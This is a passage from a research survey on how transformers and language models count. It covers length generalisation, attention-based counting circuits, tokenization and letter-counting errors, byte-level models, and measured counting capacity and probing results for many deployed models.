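Chang and Bisk reply that this is reciting the number list and checking when to stop. Their experiment supports their view because their transformers could recite the numbers to 100 but scored 0% when counting more than 50 a's. Zhou and colleagues do not expect transformers to find totals either, because a model would have to learn a sum that works for larger numbers than it saw in training. On the odd-or-even task, their models did no better than chance on sequences just five tokens longer than those in training.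 When the model wrote down intermediate results, most runs generalised to sequences of length 50 if the maximum training length was about 35 or more.

One conjecture is that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short program in RASP-L, a programming language modelled on the operations of a transformer, solves the task at every length. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) made this idea precise using a related language, C-RASP, which can count the earlier tokens that meet a condition. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that, in existing experiments on a range of problems, transformers generalised to longer inputs on the problems C-RASP can express and failed on those it cannot.

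*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the best predictor so far of whether transformers generalize to longer inputs, but notes that no general procedure can calculate how long the training examples need to be. The framework is also limited for counting because its programs answer only yes-or-no questions and do not output totals.

### Counting by attention or by lookup

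Researchers can examine a very small model closely enough to describe the method it has learned. Behrens and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to output how often each token occurs in a sequence, so for A B D D B B the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3. They distinguish two methods, which divide the computation differently between attention and the MLP block.

In relation-based counting, attention compares tokens and the MLP block only has to read off one number. Take a model with a start token and an alphabet of four letters, A to D. In the simplest construction, which leaves out the softmax, it handles the first B as follows:

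1. The B attends with weight 1 to the start token and to each of the three B's, and with weight 0 to everything else.
2. The head adds up the vectors of these tokens, and the model adds the result to the vector of the B itself.
3. The model measures this sum along the direction of the start token. The start token contributes 4, one for each letter of the alphabet, the three B's contribute 3, and the original B contributes 1. The total is 8.

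The total is 7 for a D and 6 for the A. The MLP block uses a single hidden unit to subtract 5 and get the count. With a softmax, the start token's share of the attention carries the same information, as in the earlier construction. In the trained model described earlier, the head reversed the comparison and gave matching tokens less weight than the others.

In inventory-based counting, attention only mixes the tokens together, and the MLP block has a hidden unit for every letter of the alphabet:

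1. Every position receives the average of the whole sequence, which is 1/6 A, 3/6 B and 2/6 D.
2. The model adds the token's own vector. At a B, the amount of B is now 1.5, while the amounts of A and D are still below 1.
3. Each hidden unit measures its own letter and subtracts 1. Only the B unit stays above zero, at 0.5.
4. The model multiplies by the sequence length of 6 and gets 3.

With an alphabet of 32 tokens, relation-based counting can work with one hidden unit in the MLP block, while inventory-based counting needs at least 32, so models with narrower blocks can't use it. When the block is wide enough for both methods, the weights of trained models show signs of each, and Behrens and colleagues could not tell which one a model was using. They also found that models with too few dimensions to keep the tokens' vectors separate tended to count too high. Many of these models were still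 accurate, because small errors disappear when the answer has to be a whole number.

These experiments do not test inductive counting, because the test sequences were as long as the training sequences. In the lookup example, the factor of 6 is fixed in the model's weights, so averaging over a 12-token sequence with three B's would give a count of 1.5 instead of 3.

### The same accuracy from different rules

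Golkar and colleagues show what happens when a model depends on a number that happened to stay constant in training. Their models count the 1s in each bracketed region of a sequence, such as

[ 1 0 1 ] 1 [ 1 ]

where the answers are 2 and 1. Their best model had a start token and no position encoding, and it worked in three steps:

1. Each 1 attends only to the brackets before it. If all brackets get equal weight, the share of opening brackets is 1 in the first region, 1/2 between the regions and 2/3 in the second region. This share labels each 1 with its region.
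2. To count the first region, a second attention head selects the 1s with the right label, along with the start token.
3. The 1s push the answer up and the start token pushes it down. The balance between them produces a peak near the correct count.

The start token is useful here because it occurs a fixed number of times. A model that Golkar and colleagues trained without one used the closing brackets instead, which worked just as well because there were always four of them in training. But in a sequence with only three regions, this method would count six 1s as eight, because the ratio of six 1s to three closing brackets is the same as that of eight to four. Another model used the 0s, which make up about half of a random sequence, and it failed when the sequence length changed from 512 to 300.

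All of these models did well on ordinary test sequences. Some had learned a rule that depended on the training data, but this showed only when the number of regions or the sequence length changed.

Rotary encoding can support selective counting, even though Chang and Bisk's rotary models did not learn to do it well. Golkar and colleagues got their highest accuracy without a position encoding, but their rotary models found good solutions more often and performed better with three regions. The best rotary models stored the relevant information in the parts of the vector that rotary encoding barely changes.

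### From small models to large ones

A large pretrained model learns from text that contains counts of many sizes, and counting is a tiny part of its training. A small model's failure at 51 after training on counts up to 50 doesn't mean that a large model will fail there too, but it suggests that the large model's accuracy may depend on which counts were common in its training data. Outsiders usually cannot check how common each count was.

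Large models may use the methods found in small ones, but their designs differ considerably. Behrens and colleagues' models had one layer and no position encoding, and each token could attend to the tokens after it, unlike in a language model.

Small models are more informative about what the architecture allows. In 2024, Golkar and colleagues gave GPT-4o their bracket task with four worked examples. When it answered directly, it got 19% of the region counts right in sequences of 128 tokens and 2% in sequences of 512. Writing a running tally raised these scores to 94% and 21%. Their best small transformers were close to 100% at 512 tokens without writing anything down, so GPT-4o's failure at that length was not due to a limit of transformers in general.

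Evidence about induction from inside a large model is harder to interpret. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that a linear probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items gave an average reading of about 10 at every length from 11 to 15. A probe trained on every length but one usually identified the missing length if it was between 11 and 14. The model's vectors therefore do not keep moving in a single direction as the count rises. This rules out the simplest way a large model could represent an unlimited count, but a model could also follow a general rule using a curved representation.

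## How much subword tokens explain letter-counting errors

The usual explanation for the strawberry error is that the model never sees the letters. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) calls tokenization a key factor in such failures. The explanation combines two claims, that models do not know which letters their tokens contain and that they miscount for this reason. If the first is true, a model's vector for "berry" should contain no information about the letter r. If the second is true, a model's errors should depend on how the tokenizer splits the text.

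### Letter information in token vectors

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, tested the first claim by training a small network to read a token's embedding and decide whether the token contains a given letter. Half of the test tokens contained the letter, so guessing would score 50%. Both halves had the same mix of token lengths, because long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. The network was right 84% of the time for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and 75.5% of the time for GPT-2. The embeddings in these models therefore contain a good deal of information about a token's letters, even though the models' input never shows those letters.

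To find out where this knowledge comes from, Sato and Sasano trained a small GPT-style model from scratch on web text, then repeated the training with altered texts and tokenizers. The table shows how well the probe detected letters in each case.

| Training text | Subword tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Each token replaced by its own random string, the same one every time | 53.8% | 50.0% |
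| Each letter replaced at random, differently every time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

Replacing words with fixed random strings leaves grammar and sentence meaning intact but breaks the link between a word's spelling and its meaning. In the whole-word model, this removed all letter knowledge, which had been 11.2 points above chance. English words with related meanings often share letters, as in "slip", "slide" and "slope". A model that learns from context that "walked" is a past tense also has a clue that the word contains a d. Removing inflections such as -ed and plural -s from the training text lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing both these and endings such as -ly lowered it by 3.9.

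The fixed random strings lowered the subword model's score by 12.9 points. They also destroy English spelling patterns, so this drop does not measure only the link with meaning.

The 58.2% for random letters is more surprising, because that text has no words or spelling patterns to learn from. The information comes from the tokenizer, which applies its merges in a fixed order of priority. For a word that begins with "abcd", a tokenizer that merges b and c first may produce a and bcd, while one that merges c and d first may produce ab and cd. The first tokenizer will therefore seldom leave a token ending in b next to one starting with c. Because the letters in tokens affect which tokens appear side by side, a model can learn about the letters from these patterns.

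To isolate this effect, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer containing every string of one to three letters, shuffled its merge rules and applied it to the random-letter text. The probe scored 62.4%. When they replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which removed the traces of the merge rules, the score fell to 50.1%.

Sato and Sasano also tested the effect of spelling patterns by cutting ordinary words into groups of three letters, regardless of any merge rules, so that "enterprise" became ent, erp, ris and e. The probe scored 80.3% on tokens from inside words, where the preceding letters limit what can follow, and 50.1% on tokens that began a word. The researchers attribute this 30.2-point difference to spelling patterns. With a standard subword tokenizer, the probe scored 75.3% on short tokens that began a word, and the researchers attribute the 25.2-point increase from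 50.1% to merge rules. The two differences come from separate comparisons on tokens of up to three letters, so they are not shares of a single total. The probe also did worse on longer tokens. With the standard tokenizer, it scored 80.4% on tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% on tokens of seven or more.

The probe tested only whether a token contains a letter. A model can encode that "berry" contains an r without encoding that it contains two. The clues that Sato and Sasano identified are more useful for learning whether a letter is present than for learning how many times it occurs.

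### When letter skills appear in training

People rarely write down which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) compares this information to common-sense facts that are too obvious to mention, and argues that models learn both slowly because people rarely write them down.

They trained small transformers on 19 tasks, none of which involved counting. Twelve of the tasks required letter knowledge, such as deleting every r from a sentence or writing it backwards. The tokens were random strings of four, six or eight letters, so the models could not use clues from meaning or spelling. They could connect a token with its letters only through the tasks. For example, deleting a letter from a word leaves a string no longer in the vocabulary, so the answer appears as single-letter tokens.

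Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for much of the training and then rose suddenly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens were longer. Cosma and colleagues explain this using percolation theory, which studies how a network suddenly becomes connected as links are added. Here the links join tokens to their letters, and the model begins to generalise once it has learned enough of them. For a vocabulary of V tokens with K letters each, the theory predicts that

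training steps needed ∝ √(V × K)

Doubling the vocabulary should therefore delay the rise by a factor of about 1.41. In the researchers' experiments, doubling it from 8,192 to 16,384 delayed the rise by a factor of 1.44 for a model with 45 million parameters and 1.36 for one with 150 million.

Larger models learned in fewer steps. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the 150-million-parameter model reached the rise in accuracy after 81,000 steps, while a 10-million-parameter model had not reached it after 750,000. When Cosma and colleagues added a small module that let each token attend to its own letters, the 10-million-parameter model reached it in 77,000 steps, about as quickly as the model 15 times its size.

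Natural text did not make the tasks easier for the smallest model. It never learned the letter tasks without the extra module when trained on Wikipedia sentences split by the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2. These models were thousands of times smaller than leading language models and trained only on the tasks, so we can't infer from the results when a deployed model learns the letters in its tokens. The results do suggest that large vocabularies slow this learning.

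A large vocabulary also contains many versions of the same word. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong note that "apple" occurs 11 times in GPT-4's vocabulary, with differences such as capital letters and leading spaces. Each version has its own number and embedding, so the model has to learn the same spelling separately for each one.

### Adding the spelling to the input

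Rabe, Clymo and Dong tested a remedy that keeps the tokenizer but adds each token's spelling to its vector. The new embedding of a token t is the mean of its ordinary embedding and a summary of its letters:

e(t) = ½ [ e_tok(t) + (1/α) Σᵢ Rᵢ e(bᵢ) ]

Here b₁, b₂, … are the token's first 16 bytes, and an unaccented letter is one byte. Rᵢ rotates a byte's vector by an amount that depends on its position in the token, and α keeps the two halves at a similar size. The sum for "berry" includes the vector for r twice, with different rotations, so the input now contains the number of r's.

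The researchers trained models with and without this addition on the same data in the same order. They tested the largest pair, with about 800 million parameters, on words of 4 to 10 letters. Accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting a given letter, and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. For "strawberry", the ordinary model answered 2 and the modified one answered 3. Neither model could reverse a word, and both usually wrote it forwards.

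Because only the embeddings differed, the gain is good evidence that missing letter information causes some counting errors. But the modified model still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong, even with the letters in its input. These models were small and were trained on little text by current standards, so they may have been poor at adding or at following the question. A stronger model might use the same information better.

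### Why "strawberry" is no longer a useful test

ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini failed on altered versions of "strawberry" in November 2025. Gemini failed when the word had an extra r and a stray parenthesis. Rabe and colleagues selected these examples from a few attempts to make the models fail, so the examples don't show how often such errors occurred.

The researchers' examples from January 2026 suggest that developers have trained models on the strawberry question itself. If so, a memorised answer would explain why a model succeeds on the original word and fails on a variation. Tokens hiding the letters from the model would explain this too, because a misspelled word breaks into unusual combinations of tokens that the model has rarely had to spell. Both explanations fit this result, so telling them apart requires testing many different words or changing the tokens while keeping the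 letters the same.

### Splitting the same letters differently

Zhang and colleagues changed the tokens by adding separators. They generated random strings built from two different letters, such as a and b, and asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, how many of one letter each string contained. The formats ranged from an unbroken string, with several letters per token, to letters separated by quotation marks and commas, with each letter its own token.

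The model answered directly in half of the trials and was prompted to write the running count at every step in the other half. The table shows its accuracy at counting a's, based on 1,000 strings per length range.

| Format | 10–20 letters, direct answer | 10–20 letters, written reasoning | 30–40 letters, direct answer | 30–40 letters, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
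| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

With written reasoning, the model counted letters in the longer strings correctly more than half the time when every letter was a token, but almost never when the strings were unbroken. It did better on the unbroken strings when it answered immediately instead. The model cannot keep a reliable tally without the correct number to add at each step.

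When the model answered directly, separating the letters helped for short strings but made little difference for long ones. In long strings, the model seems to have failed to add up the count even if it knew the letters, so separating them helps only when the model can also do the addition.

The pattern of mistakes also suggests that the model lacks information about the letters in its tokens. When the model reasoned in writing about unbroken strings of 30 to 40 letters, all its errors were undercounts, some of them very large. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may miss every "a" in a token such as "abaa". When each letter was its own token, most errors were undercounts of one to three.

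Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was also tested, but only with written reasoning. On the longest strings, it counted a's with 50.6% accuracy when the letters were unbroken and 91.4% when commas and spaces separated them. Adding quotation marks lowered accuracy to 87.3%, perhaps because the extra tokens made the reasoning longer.

Uzan and Pinter (2026) object in *CharBench* that separators make the input longer and unlike ordinary text, which makes the formats hard to compare. But those changes should lower accuracy, and here it rose. A better objection is that quotation marks and commas turn the string into a list like those in computer code, which may help the model copy one item at a time and could explain part of the gain. Boman proposes giving a model exactly the same string in another valid tokenization, which would avoid both problems but requires access to the model's tokenizer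 input.

More tokens alone do not make an input harder to count. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, lists of random strings had about four times as many tokens per item as the comparison lists, yet every model counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. The task only requires counting items, so the model does not need information about the characters inside each token.

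### Which words produce errors

In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues left the text unchanged and looked at which words models get wrong. They gave eight models 10,000 English words and asked for the count of every letter in each word. They marked an answer wrong if any count was wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, while four smaller open models failed on 63% to 74%.

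The researchers then measured how strongly errors correlated with various features of the words. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means that errors always rise as the feature increases.

| Feature of the word | Correlation with errors, lowest to highest across the eight models |
|---|---|
| How common the word is | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| How common its tokens are | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
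| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of repeated letters (all letters minus distinct letters) | 0.45 to 0.72 |

Models usually gave the right count for letters that occurred once, and they rarely reported letters that were not in the word. Their errors rose steeply when a letter occurred more than once. Fu and colleagues found similar error rates for letters that occurred exactly twice, whether the two copies were in one token or in two. They conclude that models can identify letters but have trouble counting them, and that tokenization is not the main problem.

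Tokenization may still contribute to the errors in the last comparison, because two different failures could produce similar error rates. When both copies of the letter are in one token, a wrong answer means the model has the wrong count for that token or falls back on a common answer such as 1. When the copies are in two tokens, the model may instead fail to add the two counts. The results fit what Sato and Sasano's probe measured, since detecting that a token contains a letter is enough for a correct answer only when the letter occurs once.

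Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations remain open, including that models favour 0 and 1 because most letters appear zero times or once in a word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that smaller versions of Gemma and Qwen answered "1" to most letter-counting questions, whatever the word.

Most of the eight models had higher error rates on common letters. Fu and colleagues attribute this to repetition, because a common letter such as e is more likely to occur twice in a word. Repetition cannot be the whole reason, because GPT-4o mini was also better at counting rare letters in Zhang and colleagues' random strings, where every letter is equally likely. When the strings had 80 to 100 fully separated letters and the model reasoned in writing, it got 61.6% of the counts right for z and 51.9% for e. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the vectors of common letters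 contain more information about their other uses, such as "a" as a word, and that this interferes with attention.

### A larger test with direct answers

Uzan and Pinter built a much larger benchmark from 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 letters. They tested seven models and required each answer to be a number with no other text. The average accuracy was 50.3%, a figure that covers four different tasks:

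| Task | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the distinct letters | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Give the position of a letter's first occurrence | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Give the position of a letter's last occurrence | 32.4% | 63.1% |

Strawberry-type questions, which ask how many times a letter occurs in a word, were the easiest of the four types. Correct answers had an average correlation of −0.307 with the true count, −0.209 with the length of the word and −0.048 with the number of tokens. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the number of tokens was 0.009. Models made more errors when the letter occurred more often, but the number of tokens made little difference.

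The link between errors and the true count could come from difficulty with addition, but it would also appear if a model often answered 1. Mistral-7B, a small open model, counted letters more accurately than Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times its size. Mistral-7B also had the strongest link between errors and the true count, at −0.531. Both results would be expected if Mistral-7B often answered 1, although the correlations alone cannot confirm that it did.

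Tokens mattered more for questions about a letter's position than for counting questions. For GPT-4o, the feature most closely related to errors was the length of the token containing the letter, with correlations of −0.245 for first occurrences and −0.259 for last occurrences. Finding a letter's position in a long token requires knowing the order of the token's letters, whereas counting the letter requires knowing only how many times it occurs.

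### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Uzan and Pinter place Zhang and colleagues among the researchers who consider tokenization crucial, and Fu and colleagues among those who consider it insignificant. They also put *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), which tested models on four kinds of question about 500 words, in the second group. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the three larger studies were designed.

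| Study | Text | What differs between the cases compared | How models answer | Effect of tokenization on counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Random strings of 10–40 letters | Separators, with the letters unchanged | Directly and with written reasoning | Up to about 80 points with written reasoning |
| Fu and colleagues | 10,000 words | Natural differences between words | Directly, all letters at once | Correlation of 0.14–0.30 between errors and number of tokens |
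| Uzan and Pinter | Strings of 4–10 letters | Natural differences between strings | Directly, one number | Average correlation of −0.048 between correct answers and number of tokens |

Nearly every word in the two studies of natural differences has several letters hidden in each token, whether it is split into two tokens or three. If hidden letters made all these words harder by the same amount, the correlation with the number of tokens would still be zero. Zhang and colleagues compared hidden letters with visible ones, a much larger difference than any between ordinary words.

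The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how difficult tokenization makes letter counting. For words of the same length, more tokens mean fewer letters per token, which makes the letters easier to look up but leaves more counts to add. These two effects could cancel out.

Tests on random strings exaggerate the role that tokenization plays in ordinary words. Most tokens in English words appear in many contexts, which give the model the clues that Sato and Sasano describe. A token such as "abaa" appears rarely, and few of its contexts would help a model learn its letters. Random strings also contain far more copies of the target letter, so a model that misjudges one token in five is almost certain to get the total wrong.

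The conclusions are therefore compatible. Separating a word's letters removes a real obstacle to counting them, most clearly when the model writes out its count. Tokenization hides the letters of ordinary words to a similar degree, so among those words, letter repetition is a better guide to which ones a model will get wrong. Neither result supports the claim that models have no information about the letters in words.

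None of the three studies includes a model released after 2024, and the trials on leading models from November 2025 were too few to give an error rate. The old scores are not reliable estimates for the leading models of 2026, which often reason in writing, and can spell out a word, before they answer.

### Models that read bytes

If letter-counting errors occur because subword tokens hide the letters, a model that processes text one byte at a time should make fewer of them. This is difficult to test because byte-level and subword models usually also differ in their training data and amount of training.

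Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) came close to a fair comparison in *Bolmo* by converting an existing model. They started with Olmo 3 7B, a subword model from the Allen Institute for AI, and trained it further to read and write bytes. As a control, they trained the original model further on the same data without converting it. They tested all three versions on CUTE, a set of English spelling and editing tasks, and EXECUTE, which has similar tasks in several languages.

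| Model | CUTE | EXECUTE |
|---|---|---|
| Original Olmo 3 | 56.9% | 55.1% |
| Olmo 3 with further training | 72.9% | 69.2% |
| Bolmo, the byte-level version | 78.6% | 71.6% |

Bolmo scores 21.7 points higher than the original model on CUTE, but the subword control also gained 16 of those points. About 0.04% of the new training data consisted of exercises in spelling, reversing and editing words, none of them words from the test. A small amount of explicit practice therefore raised the score more than the further switch to bytes did, which supports Cosma and colleagues' view that ordinary text provides too little evidence about letters.

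Reading bytes did not guarantee good results either. Three earlier byte-level models scored between 50.8% and 54.2% on CUTE, below the original Olmo 3. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that training on more text made up for the letters hidden by Olmo 3's tokens. They also observed that, without the exercises, byte-level models did not pick up character knowledge during their short training.

Bolmo reads bytes but groups them into patches that mostly follow the old token boundaries, and most of its layers work on these patches. A model without patches might gain more from reading bytes. The tests also measure spelling and editing, so the 5.7-point advantage over the control does not show that Bolmo counts better.

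*One Byte, One Token* (2026) compares a 27-billion-parameter model before and after its conversion to bytes, using tests that include counting. On the English part of EXECUTE, the score rose from 76.0% to 83.2%. On four Chinese tasks, which involved counting, finding positions and reversing text, the original model scored between 6% and 23% and the byte-level version between 25% and 37%. Both answered without written reasoning.

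Even after the conversion, the model answers most of the Chinese questions wrongly or not at all. This may be partly because a Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so the model has to combine several units before it can count the character. But the model receives every byte, so its low scores are hard to explain by hidden information alone.

Reading bytes also takes more computation, because the same text becomes a much longer sequence. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports that byte-level models predict text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same amount of computation. A developer with a fixed computing budget can improve a model's letter knowledge with less computation by adding spelling exercises to the training data than by giving up subword tokens.

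## How long a list deployed models can count

Subword tokens hide the letters in a word but not the entries in a list such as "a, a, a, a", so a model that miscounts the list cannot be failing because it doesn't know how words are spelled. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave such lists to 205 language models and measured each model's counting capacity, the longest run of identical items for which it gives the exact count more often than not.

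### Finding the point where a model loses count

The model must reply to the prompt with a single integer, the number of times "a" occurs in the list. It cannot use tools. The list starts with one item and grows by one item at a time, and only an exactly correct reply counts as a success.

The first wrong answer would be a poor measure of capacity, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model later gave a correct answer for a longer list. Dai and Fan instead look for the length that best divides the whole record into a mostly correct part and a mostly wrong part. Suppose a model has answered at n lengths, with c₁ correct answers among the first k and c₂ among the rest. Its success rates are then p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k), and the log-likelihood of a cut after k is

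ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

The counting capacity is the cut with the highest value, provided that p₁ is above one half, p₂ is below one half, and the two rates fit the record better than a single rate by more than ln n.

For example, a model might get 58 of the first 60 lengths right and 4 of the next 40. Separate success rates before and after a cut at 60 give a log-likelihood of about −21.8, while a single success rate of 62% gives −66.4. The difference of 44.6 is far above the required ln 100, or 4.6, so the capacity is 60 if no other cut fits better.

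### Results for 205 models

Many of the models can reason in writing before they answer, and Dai and Fan tested these with and without reasoning where they could. Of the 296 measurements, 256 ended because the model gave a wrong answer. The median capacity in those 256 was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. In nearly all of the other 40, the model reached its limit of 8,192 output tokens, so the result is only a lower bound.

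| Release year | Measurements | Median capacity | Median context window, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 35 | 12,288 |
| 2024 | 22 | 27 | 128,000 |
| 2025 | 106 | 44 | 230,400 |
| 2026 | 124 | 56 | 1,000,000 |

The context window, the longest input a model accepts, grew about 80-fold over these years, while the median capacity grew 1.6-fold. The 1.6-fold figure depends on only four models from 2023. Since 2024 the median has doubled, which is still small compared with the growth in context windows.

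Newer models are not always better at this task. With reasoning off, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 618 items, Opus 4.7 reached 158 and Opus 5 reached 179. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 208 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 94. DeepSeek V3.2, a large open model, reached 12.

Accuracy drops abruptly as lists get longer. Claude Fable 5 gave the right count at least 80% of the time at 313 items, but at most 20% of the time at 345. Across the models that Dai and Fan scanned repeatedly, the drop typically spanned about a tenth of the model's capacity. Scans of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small differences between models mean little.

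A model's wrong answers are repeatable enough to identify it. Dai and Fan used them to check a company that resold access to AI models, testing eight of the ten Claude names it advertised. All eight had a counting capacity of 460 to 480 items and made the same mistakes, and the company later confirmed that one model was answering under all eight names.

The measurements end with models from summer 2026, so they do not include GPT-6 or Gemini 4. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a newer test of simple tasks, found that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. These scores combine counting with many other tasks, so they do not measure counting capacity.

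Vision models show a similar pattern when they count objects in images. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that each model counts exactly up to its own limit and mostly counts too low beyond it. On photographs with 8 to 80 objects, the best model tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was right 52% of the time.

### Errors of exactly 100

When a list exceeds a model's counting capacity, the model makes two kinds of error. Some answers are round numbers with little relation to the true count. Others are off by a constant amount, usually one to five items, but often 50 or 100 in longer lists.

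Gemini 3.7 Flash's count was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors past the boundary. Dai and Fan suspected the model might lose the hundred when it wrote a number with several digits, so they asked for the answer in other formats. The count was still 100 too low in 31 of 62 errors when the model answered in English words, and in 42 of 58 when it put spaces between the digits. The model was right in 233 of 240 trials when asked for only the last digit, on lists of up to 479 items.

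The model can therefore get the hundreds wrong while getting the units right, and the format of the final answer is not the cause. But Gemini 3.7 Flash writes about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before it answers this question, and the error could occur in that reasoning. None of the models that answered directly in this test reached the lengths at which errors of 100 occur.

### Changing the symbol or the separator

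A general counting rule would work equally well for any symbol. To test whether models use such a rule, Dai and Fan gave 16 models eleven versions of the list, with different items or separators. The table shows the capacity of seven of the models on four of the versions.

| Model | a, with commas | 汉, with commas | a, with spaces | a, with section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 53 | 141 | 42 |
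| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 214 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 219 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 69 | 42 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 84 | 39 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 32 | 11 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

Replacing commas with section signs cut Claude Sonnet 5's capacity from 89 to 19 but hardly affected Gemini 3.7 Flash. The number of tokens does not explain such changes. Across the 16 models, it accounted for about 1% of the variation within a model.

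Models that did well on one version mostly did well on the others. The choice of model accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity (95% interval 50% to 88%), and the choice of symbol and separator accounted for 6%. The 6% covers only effects the models share. The remaining 18% includes effects that differ between models, such as a separator that hurts one model and not another, and random variation between scans.

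The 77% depends on which models are compared. Among six open models with similar capacities, the choice of model accounted for 39% of the variance, and the symbol and separator accounted for 30%. A capacity measured with one symbol is therefore good evidence that a model with a limit of 300 counts better than one with a limit of 30, but weak evidence that a model with a limit of 50 counts better than one with a limit of 40.

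### Why reasoning does not raise the median

Dai and Fan compared the same weights with reasoning on and off for 77 models. Turning reasoning on produced a median change in capacity of zero, although the median model used 224 times as many output tokens. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Sixteen models ran out of output tokens while reasoning. When Dai and Fan gave these sixteen four times the allowance, the median change across all 77 rose to one item, although ten of the sixteen still had no definite limit.

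The same models can carry out long procedures in other tasks. Claude Sonnet 5, which has a counting capacity of 89, followed a chain of 299 links of the form "this word points to that word". It also applied 320 additions and subtractions to a running total. Each step in these tasks has its own text, so the model can find its place again after writing down a result, which it cannot do in a row of identical items.

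The written reasoning fits this explanation. Dai and Fan classified 697 reasoning texts that ended in a wrong answer. In 247 of them, the model wrote its own copy of the list or a numbered sequence, then reported where that copy or sequence ended. One model counted to 1,000 before writing that it still had to count the actual list. In 434 of the 697, the final answer did not follow from the visible text, though some companies show only a summary of the reasoning.

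Dai and Fan also asked the models to copy a list exactly instead of counting it. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded up to 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. Claude Sonnet 5 loses count at 89 items, about a fifth of its copying limit, so a failure to reproduce the list cannot explain the miscount.

GPT-4o mini made large gains when it wrote out a tally of separated letters, which seems at odds with the zero median. But those strings mixed two letters, which gave the model more clues to its place than a row of a's does. Reasoning also helps when the items are records that a model can tell apart, although *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports that accuracy still falls in long texts.

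### The count inside six open models

Dai and Fan looked for the count inside six models with public weights: gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, Gemma 4 26B, Muse Glimmer 30B, Qwen3.6 35B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models answered directly. The researchers trained a linear probe at each of four depths in each network to read the count from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. They tested each probe on counts left out of its training.

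For lists within a model's capacity, the best probe's output, rounded to a whole number, was exactly right 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Accuracy was highest in early layers and fell by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last layer.

On lists up to 20% longer than the capacity, each extra item still raised the probe's reading in the earliest layer tested, by 0.3 to 0.5 in five models and by 0.06 in gpt-oss-20b. In the last layer, the reading fell as the list grew in all six models. No probe gave the exact count more than 11% of the time, and the models' own answers were exact more often than the probes were.

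The early layers therefore still encode that the list is getting longer, but there is no sign of an exact count that the model has but does not output. However, these probes were trained only on shorter lists and may misread longer ones, so the falling readings do not prove that the information has disappeared.

Dai and Fan tested whether the models use the count that probes detect at the last token. They changed that token's vector along the probe's direction so that the probe would output a different count, but the models' answer almost never changed. When they instead replaced the whole vector in the last layer with one from another prompt, the first token of the answer changed to match that prompt in every trial. This suggests that the direction the probes found at this position varies with the count but does not determine the answer.

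The part of the vector that determines the answer lies along the directions that the output layer turns into number tokens. This part works the same way when a model copies a number from the prompt, so models use it to output numbers in general.

**Edits across the list.** The researchers then changed the vectors at the list items, as if the model had already seen up to eight more or fewer items. In the middle layers of Gemma 4 and both gpt-oss models, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item of the shift. Random changes of the same size usually had much less effect. For lists beyond the models' capacity, the answer moved by at most 0.1 per item.

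The other three models did not respond to the edit. They may use the count in layers between the four that Dai and Fan edited, or compute it in a way that the edit does not affect.

**Transplanting the count.** The last experiment tested whether a model continues from a running count or starts again from the text. With a list of 20 items and a donor list of 26, it would go as follows:

1. Run the model on both lists.
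2. Replace the vectors of the last eight to twelve items in the 20-item list with those from the donor list, from an early layer upwards. The text stays the same.
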